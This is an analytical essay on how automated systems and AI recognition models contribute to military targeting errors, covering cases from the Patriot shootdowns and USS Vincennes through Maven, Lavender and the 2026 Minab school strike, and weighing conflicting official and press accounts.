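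Hawley doubts that putting an operator in charge is enough, because he thinks people are very poor at watching an automated system for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. Experiments on automation bias have also explored this problem. An Army general described the job to his colleagues as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had warned about the problem in a 1992 paper, but the Army, pleased with Patriot's performance in the Gulf War, reduced both the training and the experience of its crews. Hawley concludes that a system with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even if the rules require human control.

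Tighter control can also put people at risk. After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to get permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending, so the new rule led to no deaths, but Hawley attributes that to luck.

### Flight PS752

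A fixed-rule system can also mislead its crew when all its rules are sound. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian missile unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 shortly after takeoff from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had just fired missiles at US positions in Iraq, and its air defences were on high alert for a counterattack.

The unit was mobile, and its crew had to set which way was north. A mistake in this setting shifts every direction on the screen by the same angle. According to the *Factual Report* that Iran's civil aviation authority published in July 2020, the crew did not do this alignment, which left an error of 107 degrees. Iran's final report, in 2021, gave the error as 105 degrees. The airliner was coming from the airport, which was to the southeast, but on the operator's screen it would have appeared to come from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

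This was a human input error, which the software carried through its calculations. The radar detected a real aircraft, and the computer plotted it correctly relative to the incorrect north it had been given. Nothing in the published findings suggests that a rule malfunctioned or that the system launched by itself.

By Iran's account, the operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but his message never arrived, and he fired without approval. Janes, a defence publisher, notes that the centre might have noticed the radar's alignment error if it had received the message. A second person could have helped here because the centre would not have depended on the misaligned radar.

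Iran has an interest in blaming one crew. The most thorough outside check on its account is the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), whose investigators also had classified intelligence. They agreed that the missile unit's radar was probably misaligned and that the operator probably mistook the airliner for a hostile target. They had no evidence against Iran's claim that he fired without approval. But they concluded that a misaligned radar should never have been enough to bring down an airliner. Senior Iranian officials had placed missile units on high alert beside an international airport, left the airspace open and warned no airlines.

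The Canadian team also doubted Iran's account of how the error arose. Iran says it happened when the crew moved the unit 100 metres, a little over an hour before the shootdown. *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of the Canadian analysis, calls this claim "unsubstantiated and questionable" and asks why the unit's commanders didn't notice the problem and order the unit to stand down. Only Iran has full access to the evidence, so the misalignment is likely but not proven.

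### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, a US Navy cruiser, misread largely correct data and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with about 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off, seven minutes before it was shot down, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed those minutes from the tapes of Aegis, the ship's radar and combat computer system.

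The misidentification began early in the flight, when a sailor's console picked up a military IFF code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. The sailor had pointed his IFF equipment at the area of the airport, and it did not follow the moving aircraft unless he adjusted it by hand. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The code never appeared again, but the airliner remained labelled an F-14.

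In the last minute or so before the launch, another crewman reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship. The tapes show that it climbed the whole way, as his own screen would have shown. A Navy medical team suggested that stress had produced "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack perceive the facts that fit one. The officer who advised the captain on air threats could have checked the altitude on his console, but he trusted the men who made the report and passed it on. The captain was absorbed in the gunboat fight and had less than a minute to decide. When the missiles struck, the airliner was at 13,500 feet and inside its assigned air corridor.

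Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that one more piece of information would have settled the matter, since the aircraft was heading for the ship and ignoring its warnings. Crowe was also more protective of the crew in his endorsement than Crist was, and he assigned the main responsibility to Iran.

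The display made the mistake easier to make. The large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time, so they had to check a separate readout for it. Crowe recommended finding a way to mark each aircraft on the large screens as ascending or descending. That small piece of automation would have shown everyone watching the screens that the report was false.

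Some later writers say the crew overruled a machine that was correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* states that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. It uses the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice when it is right.

The official inquiry doesn't support this. Crowe wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", and that this still required human judgement. The system recorded a steady climb, a position inside a commercial air corridor and an IFF code in a mode that airliners use. A person could have recognised an airliner from those facts, and one officer did suggest that it might be a commercial aircraft. But the inquiry describes no output that identified it as one, and the crew first designated it "unidentified assumed hostile". A correct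 identification would also have helped the Pentagon defend an expensive system, so its failure to mention one suggests there was none. The *Vincennes* crew failed to read accurate data, which is a different problem from distrusting a machine's advice and calls for different remedies.

### The USS Gettysburg

Another Aegis cruiser, the USS *Gettysburg*, shot down a friendly F/A-18 on 22 December 2024 as the jet was returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Both aviators survived. The ship also nearly hit a second jet. Houthi forces from Yemen had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft in the Red Sea more than 200 times since October 2023.

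According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found that the IFF system had been failing for weeks and that the strike group had done almost nothing about it. The data network connecting the ships and jets also had regular outages. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* cites an account that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average.

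The watch changed while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators didn't know about the IFF malfunction, so the jets appeared to them as unknown contacts. The operators should still have recognised the aircraft as friendly from "multiple data points".

The investigators were harder on this crew than Crowe had been on the crew of the *Vincennes*. Task & Purpose reported their finding that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, so time pressure, which was central to Crowe's defence of the *Vincennes*, was not an adequate excuse. The U.S. Navy blamed a lack of joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and too little "forceful backup", its term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is about to err.

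So the input failed first, and the crew then failed to make up for it. The software had no correct identification to show, so "unknown" was an accurate label. But that label could mean either that an aircraft was refusing to identify itself or that the ship's own equipment was broken. Operators who knew about the fault would have had good reason to doubt the screen. Those who had just come on watch did not know about it, and they took the missing identification as a sign of an enemy.

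## Recognition models that misidentify people and objects

After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado, investigators could read the rule that had classified the jet as a missile and see that it was too broad. A recognition model has no such written rule, so people have to find its mistakes by comparing its output with what the person or object actually was. In a war, they may learn that only after the strike, if at all.

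### From image to label

Engineers who want a model to find trucks start with images in which people have marked every truck. One algorithm may need 10,000 such images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of *Project Maven*, a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. A computer stores each image as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. The model multiplies these numbers by adjustable values called weights and adds the results, repeating the process through many layers. It then produces a score between 0 and 1 for each kind of object at each place in the image.

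The weights start out random, so the early scores are useless. Training software compares each score with the human label, adjusts the weights slightly to bring the score closer to the label, and repeats this until the scores match most of the labels.

In use, the model scores images that nobody has labelled. The software reports an object only when its score is above a set threshold. Suppose the model gives one patch of desert a score of 0.83 for "truck". The analyst sees a box marked "truck" if the threshold is 0.7, but no box if it is 0.9.

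A recognition model's score of 0.83 for "truck" is a degree of match, and doesn't necessarily mean an 83% chance that the object is a truck. Engineers can estimate that chance by collecting many objects with similar scores and counting the real trucks, but the estimate holds only for conditions like those of the test. In 2017, Maven's early models labelled clouds over Somalia as flying school buses. In Afghanistan the next year, they labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings. A person would rule out a flying school bus because they know that buses don't fly, but the models used only patterns in the image.

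Software can score people in much the same way, using facts such as whom they phone and where they spend the night. Its training examples are people whom intelligence officers believe to be members of an armed group. This is harder than finding trucks, because an analyst who doubts a label can look at the truck again, but no photograph shows whether a man belongs to an armed group. The training labels are also intelligence judgements, and some of them will be wrong. Viveros Álvarez (2024) warns in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* that a model could flag people over remote or irrelevant links, such as having attended the same school as a fighter.

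### Thresholds and base rates

Lowering the score at which the software reports a target makes it report more of the real targets, but also more things that are not targets. Raising it has the opposite effect. No setting prevents both missed targets and false alarms unless every real target scores higher than everything else, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. People therefore have to choose a setting based on how bad each kind of error would be. A rescue team searching for a lost hiker can tolerate hundreds of false alarms, but a unit choosing what to bomb should accept far fewer, even if it misses some enemy vehicles.

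The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on the base rate, meaning how many of the vehicles are hostile, as much as on the threshold. Suppose 100,000 vehicles cross an area and 100 of them are hostile. A detector that finds 90% of the hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 90 hostile vehicles and 999 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

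The middle row of this table shows that result. The other rows show how the same imaginary detector might perform at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Hostile vehicles found | Hostile vehicles missed | Harmless vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% |
| High | 60 | 40 | 100 | 38% |

Even with the high threshold, most flags are wrong, and the detector misses 40 hostile vehicles. A vendor could truthfully advertise the detector as 99% accurate at the middle setting, where it classifies about 99,000 of the 100,000 vehicles correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

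If 10,000 of the 100,000 vehicles were hostile, the same detector at the middle setting would produce 9,000 correct flags and 900 false ones, so 91% of its flags would be right. This is one reason some US planners, as Manson describes in Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026), would accept more errors at sea than in a city. They expect civilian ships to have left the area, so that almost everything still there is hostile. The arithmetic supports their view if the civilian ships really have left. In a city, most people and vehicles are civilian even during heavy fighting.

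A detector that narrows 100,000 vehicles down to 1,089 saves analysts a great deal of work, even though most of the 1,089 are harmless. It becomes dangerous if an analyst who is told that it finds 90% of hostile vehicles assumes that 90% of the vehicles it flags are hostile.

Checking the 1,089 flagged vehicles with a different method that has the same error rates would leave 81 hostile and about 10 harmless vehicles flagged, so nearly nine in ten of the remaining flags would be right. But this works only if the two methods make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both are models trained on the same images.

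### Published accuracy figures

Few accuracy figures for military detectors are public, and most concern Project Maven. Its first combat trial took place in the Middle East in December 2017, on video from small ScanEagle drones. In the first few days, the software correctly identified people, vehicles and types of building about 60% of the time. After quick updates, it reached about 80% a week into the trial, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

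The early results from Somalia sound much worse. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections there were wrong, and that special operators at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Both results could be right. If 80% was the share of real objects that the software named correctly, it could still have produced more false detections than true ones, as the imaginary detector does. Nobody can compare the figures properly without knowing how they were defined.

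The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Maven for targeting in 2020. In the corps's tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These results suggest that replacing the analysts with Maven would have produced labels much faster, but more of them would have been wrong.

Recognition models can also prevent errors by detecting people whom human analysts miss or notice late. The Economist's review describes an American drone crew that was about to strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd who had walked into view 40 seconds earlier. The Maven team later ran the same video through its software, which detected him in less than a second. Kraus reports another case, in which an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes during a live raid after every human screener had missed them. These cases suggest that people and models overlook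 different things, which is a good argument for using both. But they are only two cases, and Kraus wonders whether Manson's sources sometimes gave her a curated view of the project.

*Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still making ten false detections for every square kilometre it assessed in Ukraine, long after US forces began using it to find Russian equipment there. At that rate, a search of 1,000 square kilometres would produce 10,000 false detections. The 18th Airborne Corps passed 267 possible targets to Ukraine on its busiest day, so people or other software must have been discarding a great many detections. The quality of the final list depended heavily on that sorting. One officer used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe how quickly he reviewed detections.

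Image recognition has improved since most of these tests. Outsiders can't easily judge how much better the models used over Iran in 2026 were, because Maven's budget is classified and the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years.

### When conditions change

Some of the worst results came from distribution shift, where the images a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines. The people looked much the same, but the background was thick green jungle instead of the dusty yellow ground in the training images. The models had probably learned to detect people partly by their contrast with the background.

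Weather and battle damage can have the same effect. In Ukraine, Maven's algorithms performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off. A soldier who hears that some tanks have lost their turrets can use that information at once, whereas a model usually has to be trained on new examples.

Users may not notice when a recognition model performs worse in a new setting. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, describe a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A version trained on Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. They note that operators can easily see some failures of this kind but not others. The software still draws boxes around objects, and may even give an unfamiliar object a high confidence score. Probasco and colleagues want armed forces to test each system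 under varied conditions and tell users where it performs badly. This would help, although no test can cover equipment that an enemy has not yet shown.

Engineers can fix some of these errors quickly. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US targeting team had models that nobody had adapted to snow or tanks. According to Manson, the team gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long armoured column heading for Kyiv, and had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight. The models then began to find useful targets. But nobody could photograph the column until it was on the road, so the models were at their weakest at the start of the war. In 2021 and 2022, the Maven team also cut its more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

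Recognising objects at sea is even harder, because armed forces have often not kept the data. When the team tried to build a model to find submarines, it learned that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. Models that had to run on drones could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson reports that automatic target recognition on the drones has not been successful so far.

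An enemy can also cause distribution shift deliberately by covering a tank with netting or building a decoy. Some disguises put civilians at risk. Viveros Álvarez warns that if fighters misuse one ambulance, a model might come to treat every ambulance as a target. She also describes how an attacker could design inputs that make a model classify civilian infrastructure as military. Both examples are hypothetical, but human soldiers have long faced the same problem with fighters who hide among civilians.

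### The van at Barisha

A detector that works correctly can also contribute to a civilian's death. On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. US aircraft fired on three men in a van about 300 metres away, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The survivor, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost part of his right arm and the full use of his left hand.

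*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, reports that most US surveillance was focused on the compound that night. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack. The version Airwars published, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), attributes this part of the story to Manson's reporting.

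Michigan Public (2023) carried two conflicting accounts of who was in the van. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said the van "displayed hostile intent, came toward us, and it was destroyed". Barakat told NPR that he and his friends had finished work at an olive press and were taking the shortest road home, unaware that American troops were nearby. *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (Michigan Public, 2020) reports that the Pentagon maintained the two dead men were combatants but found no weapons. The Pentagon rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a later review. Barakat's account is more convincing than the Pentagon's, which has little public evidence behind it.

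If he is right, the model correctly detected a vehicle, and people decided that it was hostile. A defender of Maven could fairly call the deaths a human error. But the detection directed a commander's attention, during a raid, to a van that nobody had been watching, and the label "vehicle" contained no information about the people inside. A more accurate detector would have found the same van. The troops might have noticed it anyway as it came closer, and a commander does need to know what is approaching his soldiers. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, and Shabibi's finding that civilian deaths in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there has other possible explanations.

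Investigators often can't establish even this much. In February 2024, US aircraft struck targets in Iraq, and an official at Central Command said that computer vision had helped identify threats there. The Pentagon later admitted the strikes killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports both the official's boast about AI and a later statement from Central Command that it "did not know". Without a record of which detections led to which strikes, nobody can say whether a false label contributed to al-Rawi's death.

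### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel has used two systems in Gaza that reportedly propose targets on a much larger scale. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, covers buildings and other structures. A model's output for these can also be wrong because a building's recorded use is out of date. Lavender, as Wood and colleagues describe it, ranks people by how likely they are to be a threat and flags those with the highest scores. Someone has to decide how high a score must be for a person to be flagged.

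Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the army relied on the system almost completely in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. They said it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it made "errors" in about 10% of cases. Some of the people it marked had only a loose connection to an armed group, or none.

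The 10% is almost certainly a share of the people marked. More than two million people lived in Gaza, so a system that wrongly marked 10% of everyone outside the armed groups would have produced a list several times longer than 37,000. If so, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. If Lavender scored the whole population, it wrongly marked less than 0.2% of it. That false positive rate would be impressively low in many other uses, but here it could mean that thousands of people were wrongly exposed to an air strike.

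The human check the officers described would have caught few of these mistakes. One said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. That can catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man with no connection to an armed group. According to the officers, the army did not require them to examine the intelligence behind a score.

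The Israeli military rejects this account. It said it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Fortune (2024), which reported the denial, could not verify the officers' account. In a longer extract in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the military added that the database was not a list of confirmed operatives whom it could attack. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, similarly describe the tools as only "a very preliminary" part of the process, followed by more careful work.

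The military also says that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. The Conversation contrasts this with a Middle East Eye report in which an Israeli intelligence source said that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". These statements could both be true, because people under pressure may not follow a rule. The conflicting accounts of what Lavender does are harder to reconcile, because a database that only cross-references sources would not give anyone a score.

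The officers' account deserves considerable weight because six people with first-hand experience gave it and the military has an obvious interest in denying it. The exact figures deserve less weight, since the 20 seconds is one man's description of his own habit and the 10% depends on what the army counted as an error. The military has not published test results or a sample of checked cases, either of which would help settle the matter.

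By its own count, the Israeli army attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. That was more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014, according to Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a fiercely critical essay in +972. The essay recounts a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, at which the chief of staff reported strikes on 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000, and the general answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. Lowering the score threshold is the quickest way to get more names from a ranked list, but the added names have lower scores than those already there. The exchange does not show that anyone lowered a threshold as a result.

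Ben Daniel argues that the main danger was the number of people AI made it possible to attack, rather than the machine's errors. The officers' account partly supports this. They said that the army usually bombed marked men at home, often at night with their families present, because the men were easier to find there. If a marked man really was a junior fighter, Lavender had made no error, so the 10% error rate does not include any harm to his wife and children.

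## Outdated target data and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a naval compound belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. US officials who spoke anonymously about the inquiry said American military records still listed it as part of the compound. The people who prepared the target relied on this outdated record, and by several accounts AI-enabled software helped add the site to the first day's strike list. Nobody has suggested that a recognition model mislabelled the school.

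### How working software passes on a wrong record

Suppose a target record, last checked in 2013, lists a building as a barracks, but the building became a clinic in 2016. When a planner asks for every military site in the district, the software searches the records by function and returns the clinic along with the real barracks. Another program ranks the results according to the commander's priorities, and a third picks a weapon that suits the size of the building. The missile then hits the clinic, at exactly the coordinates in the record.

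Engineers could test all three programs and find no fault, because none of them checks what the building is used for. The mistake began as an outdated database entry, but the approving officer sees a ranked target with a matching weapon and a flight time. This detail can make it seem that someone has looked at the building recently.

Armed forces have ways to stop such an error. An analyst can compare the record with a recent source, such as last week's satellite image, and software can warn users when the last check is too old. Planners also compare proposed targets with no-strike lists of protected places such as schools and hospitals. But these lists go out of date too. If nobody has added the clinic, a search finds no match, just as it would for a real barracks.

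### From naval compound to school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the IRGC base in a single compound. By 2016, a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017, so the public could have seen signs of a school nine years before the strike.

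The neighbouring military base was still in use, and the record was wrong about one building, the school. The news agency AP, which reconstructed the attack in the summer of 2026, reports that the school was one of more than 30 named Shajareh Tayyebeh, or "Good Tree". These schools serve families with close ties to the IRGC or other state institutions, though many of the pupils in Minab were local children without such ties. The base and the school's ties help explain the mistake, but they did not make the school a lawful target.

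At least one American analyst noticed the changes. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, dates the analyst's note to 2019 and attributes the failure to that missed note and to unconnected systems. A US official similarly told AP that the analyst's discovery did not become widely enough known among military and intelligence staffs, and that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school. The New Arab cites a CNN source who said that a separate surveillance tool had also picked up the changes, but that its findings never reached the target database.

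These two accounts may describe the same discovery, since the analyst could have been using the tool. In either case, part of the US military had the right information for years, but nobody moved it into the record that planners used, a problem that a better camera or a more skilled analyst would not have solved.

Updating the no-strike list could also have caught the mistake. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told AP that the office, which Congress ordered created in 2022, had been updating these lists until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff. An unnamed former Pentagon official called the bombing a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. The cuts removed staff who might have found the mistake, but they are only part of the explanation. The record had already been wrong for about nine years when Hegseth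 took office, and Bryant himself said that people at the Pentagon already knew the no-strike list was out of date.

### The warnings and the approval

The Minab compound would have been a deliberate target, one that planners choose in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor article that draws on interviews with former military leaders, describes the usual procedure. US Central Command maintains a list of such targets, which the military has compiled over decades and its lawyers examine. Reviewers recheck the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can request a detailed software comparison of old and new satellite images.

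It is unclear whether anyone asked for current images of the Minab site to be compared with older ones. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, notes that a playground and sports markings had been visible for years, and a reviewer could have recognised those in a single recent image. Albergotti's sources were therefore probably too generous in thinking that reviewers who did not make the comparison would have had little reason for doubt.

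Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (CNN, July) that critical databases contained warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. According to The New Arab, the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and came with instructions to re-verify old intelligence.

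Commanders could have responded to such alerts by holding back every site without a recent check and accepting a shorter target list for the first day. A commander could say in defence that an alert shows only that a record is old, not that the building is a school. If most of the records for Iran carried the same alert, it would not have helped anyone decide which ones to check first. But if CNN's sources are right, senior officers knew that the data might be wrong and chose to move quickly anyway.

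The most detailed account of what happened next comes from a Bloomberg investigation based on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Military records still labelled the site as an IRGC facility, and the Maven Smart System recommended it among the sites to attack on the first day. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked this to the staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision and did not report that the software ordered the attack.

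### The missiles and the death toll

The strike came on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., according to AP, and when the news reached Minab, teachers started calling parents to collect their children. At 10:15, state media announced that schools nationwide were closing. In testimony that Airwars (2026) collected, a surviving teacher said the first missile hit at around 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. Many children were still waiting for their parents. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that area too.

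The wrong record probably affected the timing of the strike as well as the choice of building. Planners who believed they were attacking a naval facility had no reason to think about school hours. Striking the same building at night would still have been a serious mistake, but it might have killed very few people.

Counts of the dead have varied widely. Two early American reports, OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), gave totals of at least 165 and at least 175. The main later figures are lower:

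| Who counted | Deaths | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in the days after the strike | 168 | Total dead; a version that CNN cites has 168 children and 14 adults |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a driver, a pharmacy technician and a fetus |
| Airwars, updated October 2026 | At least 157 | People whom researchers identified by name, 123 of them children |
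| UN fact-finding mission, 2026 | 157 | Includes 123 boys and girls |

The best current figure is at least 157 dead, including 123 children. Early totals were less reliable because the explosions left many bodies unrecognisable. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that about 40% could not be identified at first, and many families had to wait for DNA tests. Outside researchers had little access because Iran restricted foreign journalists and shut down the internet. The earlier count of 168 also became a political symbol, and Iran's football team wore the number on pins at the World Cup months after the local prosecutor had lowered the count.

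### What the Pentagon has published

As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had still not released its findings on the strike, according to the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The military opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. Members of Congress say that the investigating officer, who came from outside Central Command, submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command has kept it since then. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November elections. Five days later, Hegseth told a reporter that an investigation was still under way (Rupar, 2026).

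By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul and to give details. A US official told CNN that the Minab report needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That might justify a long investigation, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon couldn't publish the basic facts.

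Satellite images show when the site changed, and Airwars has named the dead. The UN mission concluded that a US airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The US military has said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the IRGC base. President Trump told reporters, "I don't think it was us," but he also accepted in a Fox News interview that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have led to the incident.

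Almost everything known about the targeting process comes from anonymous officials. Their accounts of the outdated record deserve a lot of confidence, because several news organisations reported it and it fits the satellite images. The claim that warnings were bypassed rests mainly on CNN's three sources. The claims that Maven recommended the site and that staff trusted the system too much rest mainly on Bloomberg's sources. Many later articles repeat these reports, so they add little evidence.

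### Accounts of AI's role

The first explanation to spread in public was that AI had chosen the school, and much of the suspicion fell on Claude, the Anthropic language model that was then part of Maven. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly a thousand targets on the first day. But a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that the model did not draw up target lists, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also concluded that a chatbot had apparently not played a decisive part. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but it is still plausible because the compound was probably on Central Command's list long before the military had language models.

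On 18 March, Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. In April, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof made a related argument in Lawfare. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with the Kabul strike and a 2015 US attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. CNN's reports in July shifted attention from the analysts who had missed the school to the commanders who had bypassed the warnings.

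Attention returned to AI in September, when Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command personnel had placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. Some headlines then went further than the evidence. The summary of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), for example, lists outdated intelligence and reduced civilian-harm staffing as well as reliance on Palantir's system. Palantir denied responsibility and said there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

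In October, David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, said he believed that AI had helped with the targeting but that a person had made the final call. He did not present any evidence from the investigation. O'Connor's November article lists outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI as the causes officials had given to the press. It also reports that former officials thought AI systems in the war largely performed as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

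These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Semafor's sources explained where the wrong information came from, and Bloomberg's explained how it moved from a database to a strike list. People could have caused the original mistake and then trusted software that repeated it. Palantir's denial is also consistent with this version, because a program that correctly ranks a false record has not malfunctioned. Even without a bug, letting a record with an expired check reach the list of recommendations may have been a design flaw.

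It is unclear whether the school would have survived a slower process without Maven. Human reviewers had failed for years to correct the record, and an IRGC naval base about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz was a likely early target in any war with Iran, with or without AI. On the other hand, reviewers with more hours for each target would have had a better chance of noticing a playground. Steven Feldstein, a former US official at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators' time to review targets was "exceedingly small". Commanders were in a hurry for reasons unrelated to software, but the software made it possible to prepare so many targets at that speed. The evidence so far suggests that AI was a contributing factor and that the main causes were the outdated record and the decision to bypass the warnings.

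### Would AI have caught the error?

Albergotti goes further than his sources' point about blame and argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts. He writes that a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have prevented the strike. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

The point about images is plausible. Software that compares pictures from 2013 and 2016 should be able to find a new fence, and if CNN's source is right, a surveillance tool did pick up the changes. In tests, Maven's accuracy at identifying objects fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. That doesn't refute the point, because a fence stays where it is and analysts had about ten years to get a clear picture of it.

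However, a new fence is weak evidence of a school. Military bases also add fences and entrances, so a program that flags every change would create a lot of work. Suppose a target list has 5,000 old entries, 2,000 of the sites have visibly changed, and 20 of those are now civilian. A perfect change detector would flag all 2,000 changed sites, of which only 1% would be civilian. It would still be useful because analysts could set aside the 3,000 unchanged sites for the moment, but someone would have to examine the other 2,000 before the war began.

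A web search could provide more specific evidence, because a listing may identify a place as a school. A language model could search Persian-language listings for thousands of sites far faster than human analysts could. It would need to match each listing to the right building, and a search by name could easily find the wrong school when more than 30 share that name. An enemy could also post false listings to protect real bases. Even so, a listing that contradicts the target record is a good reason to delay a strike until a person has checked.

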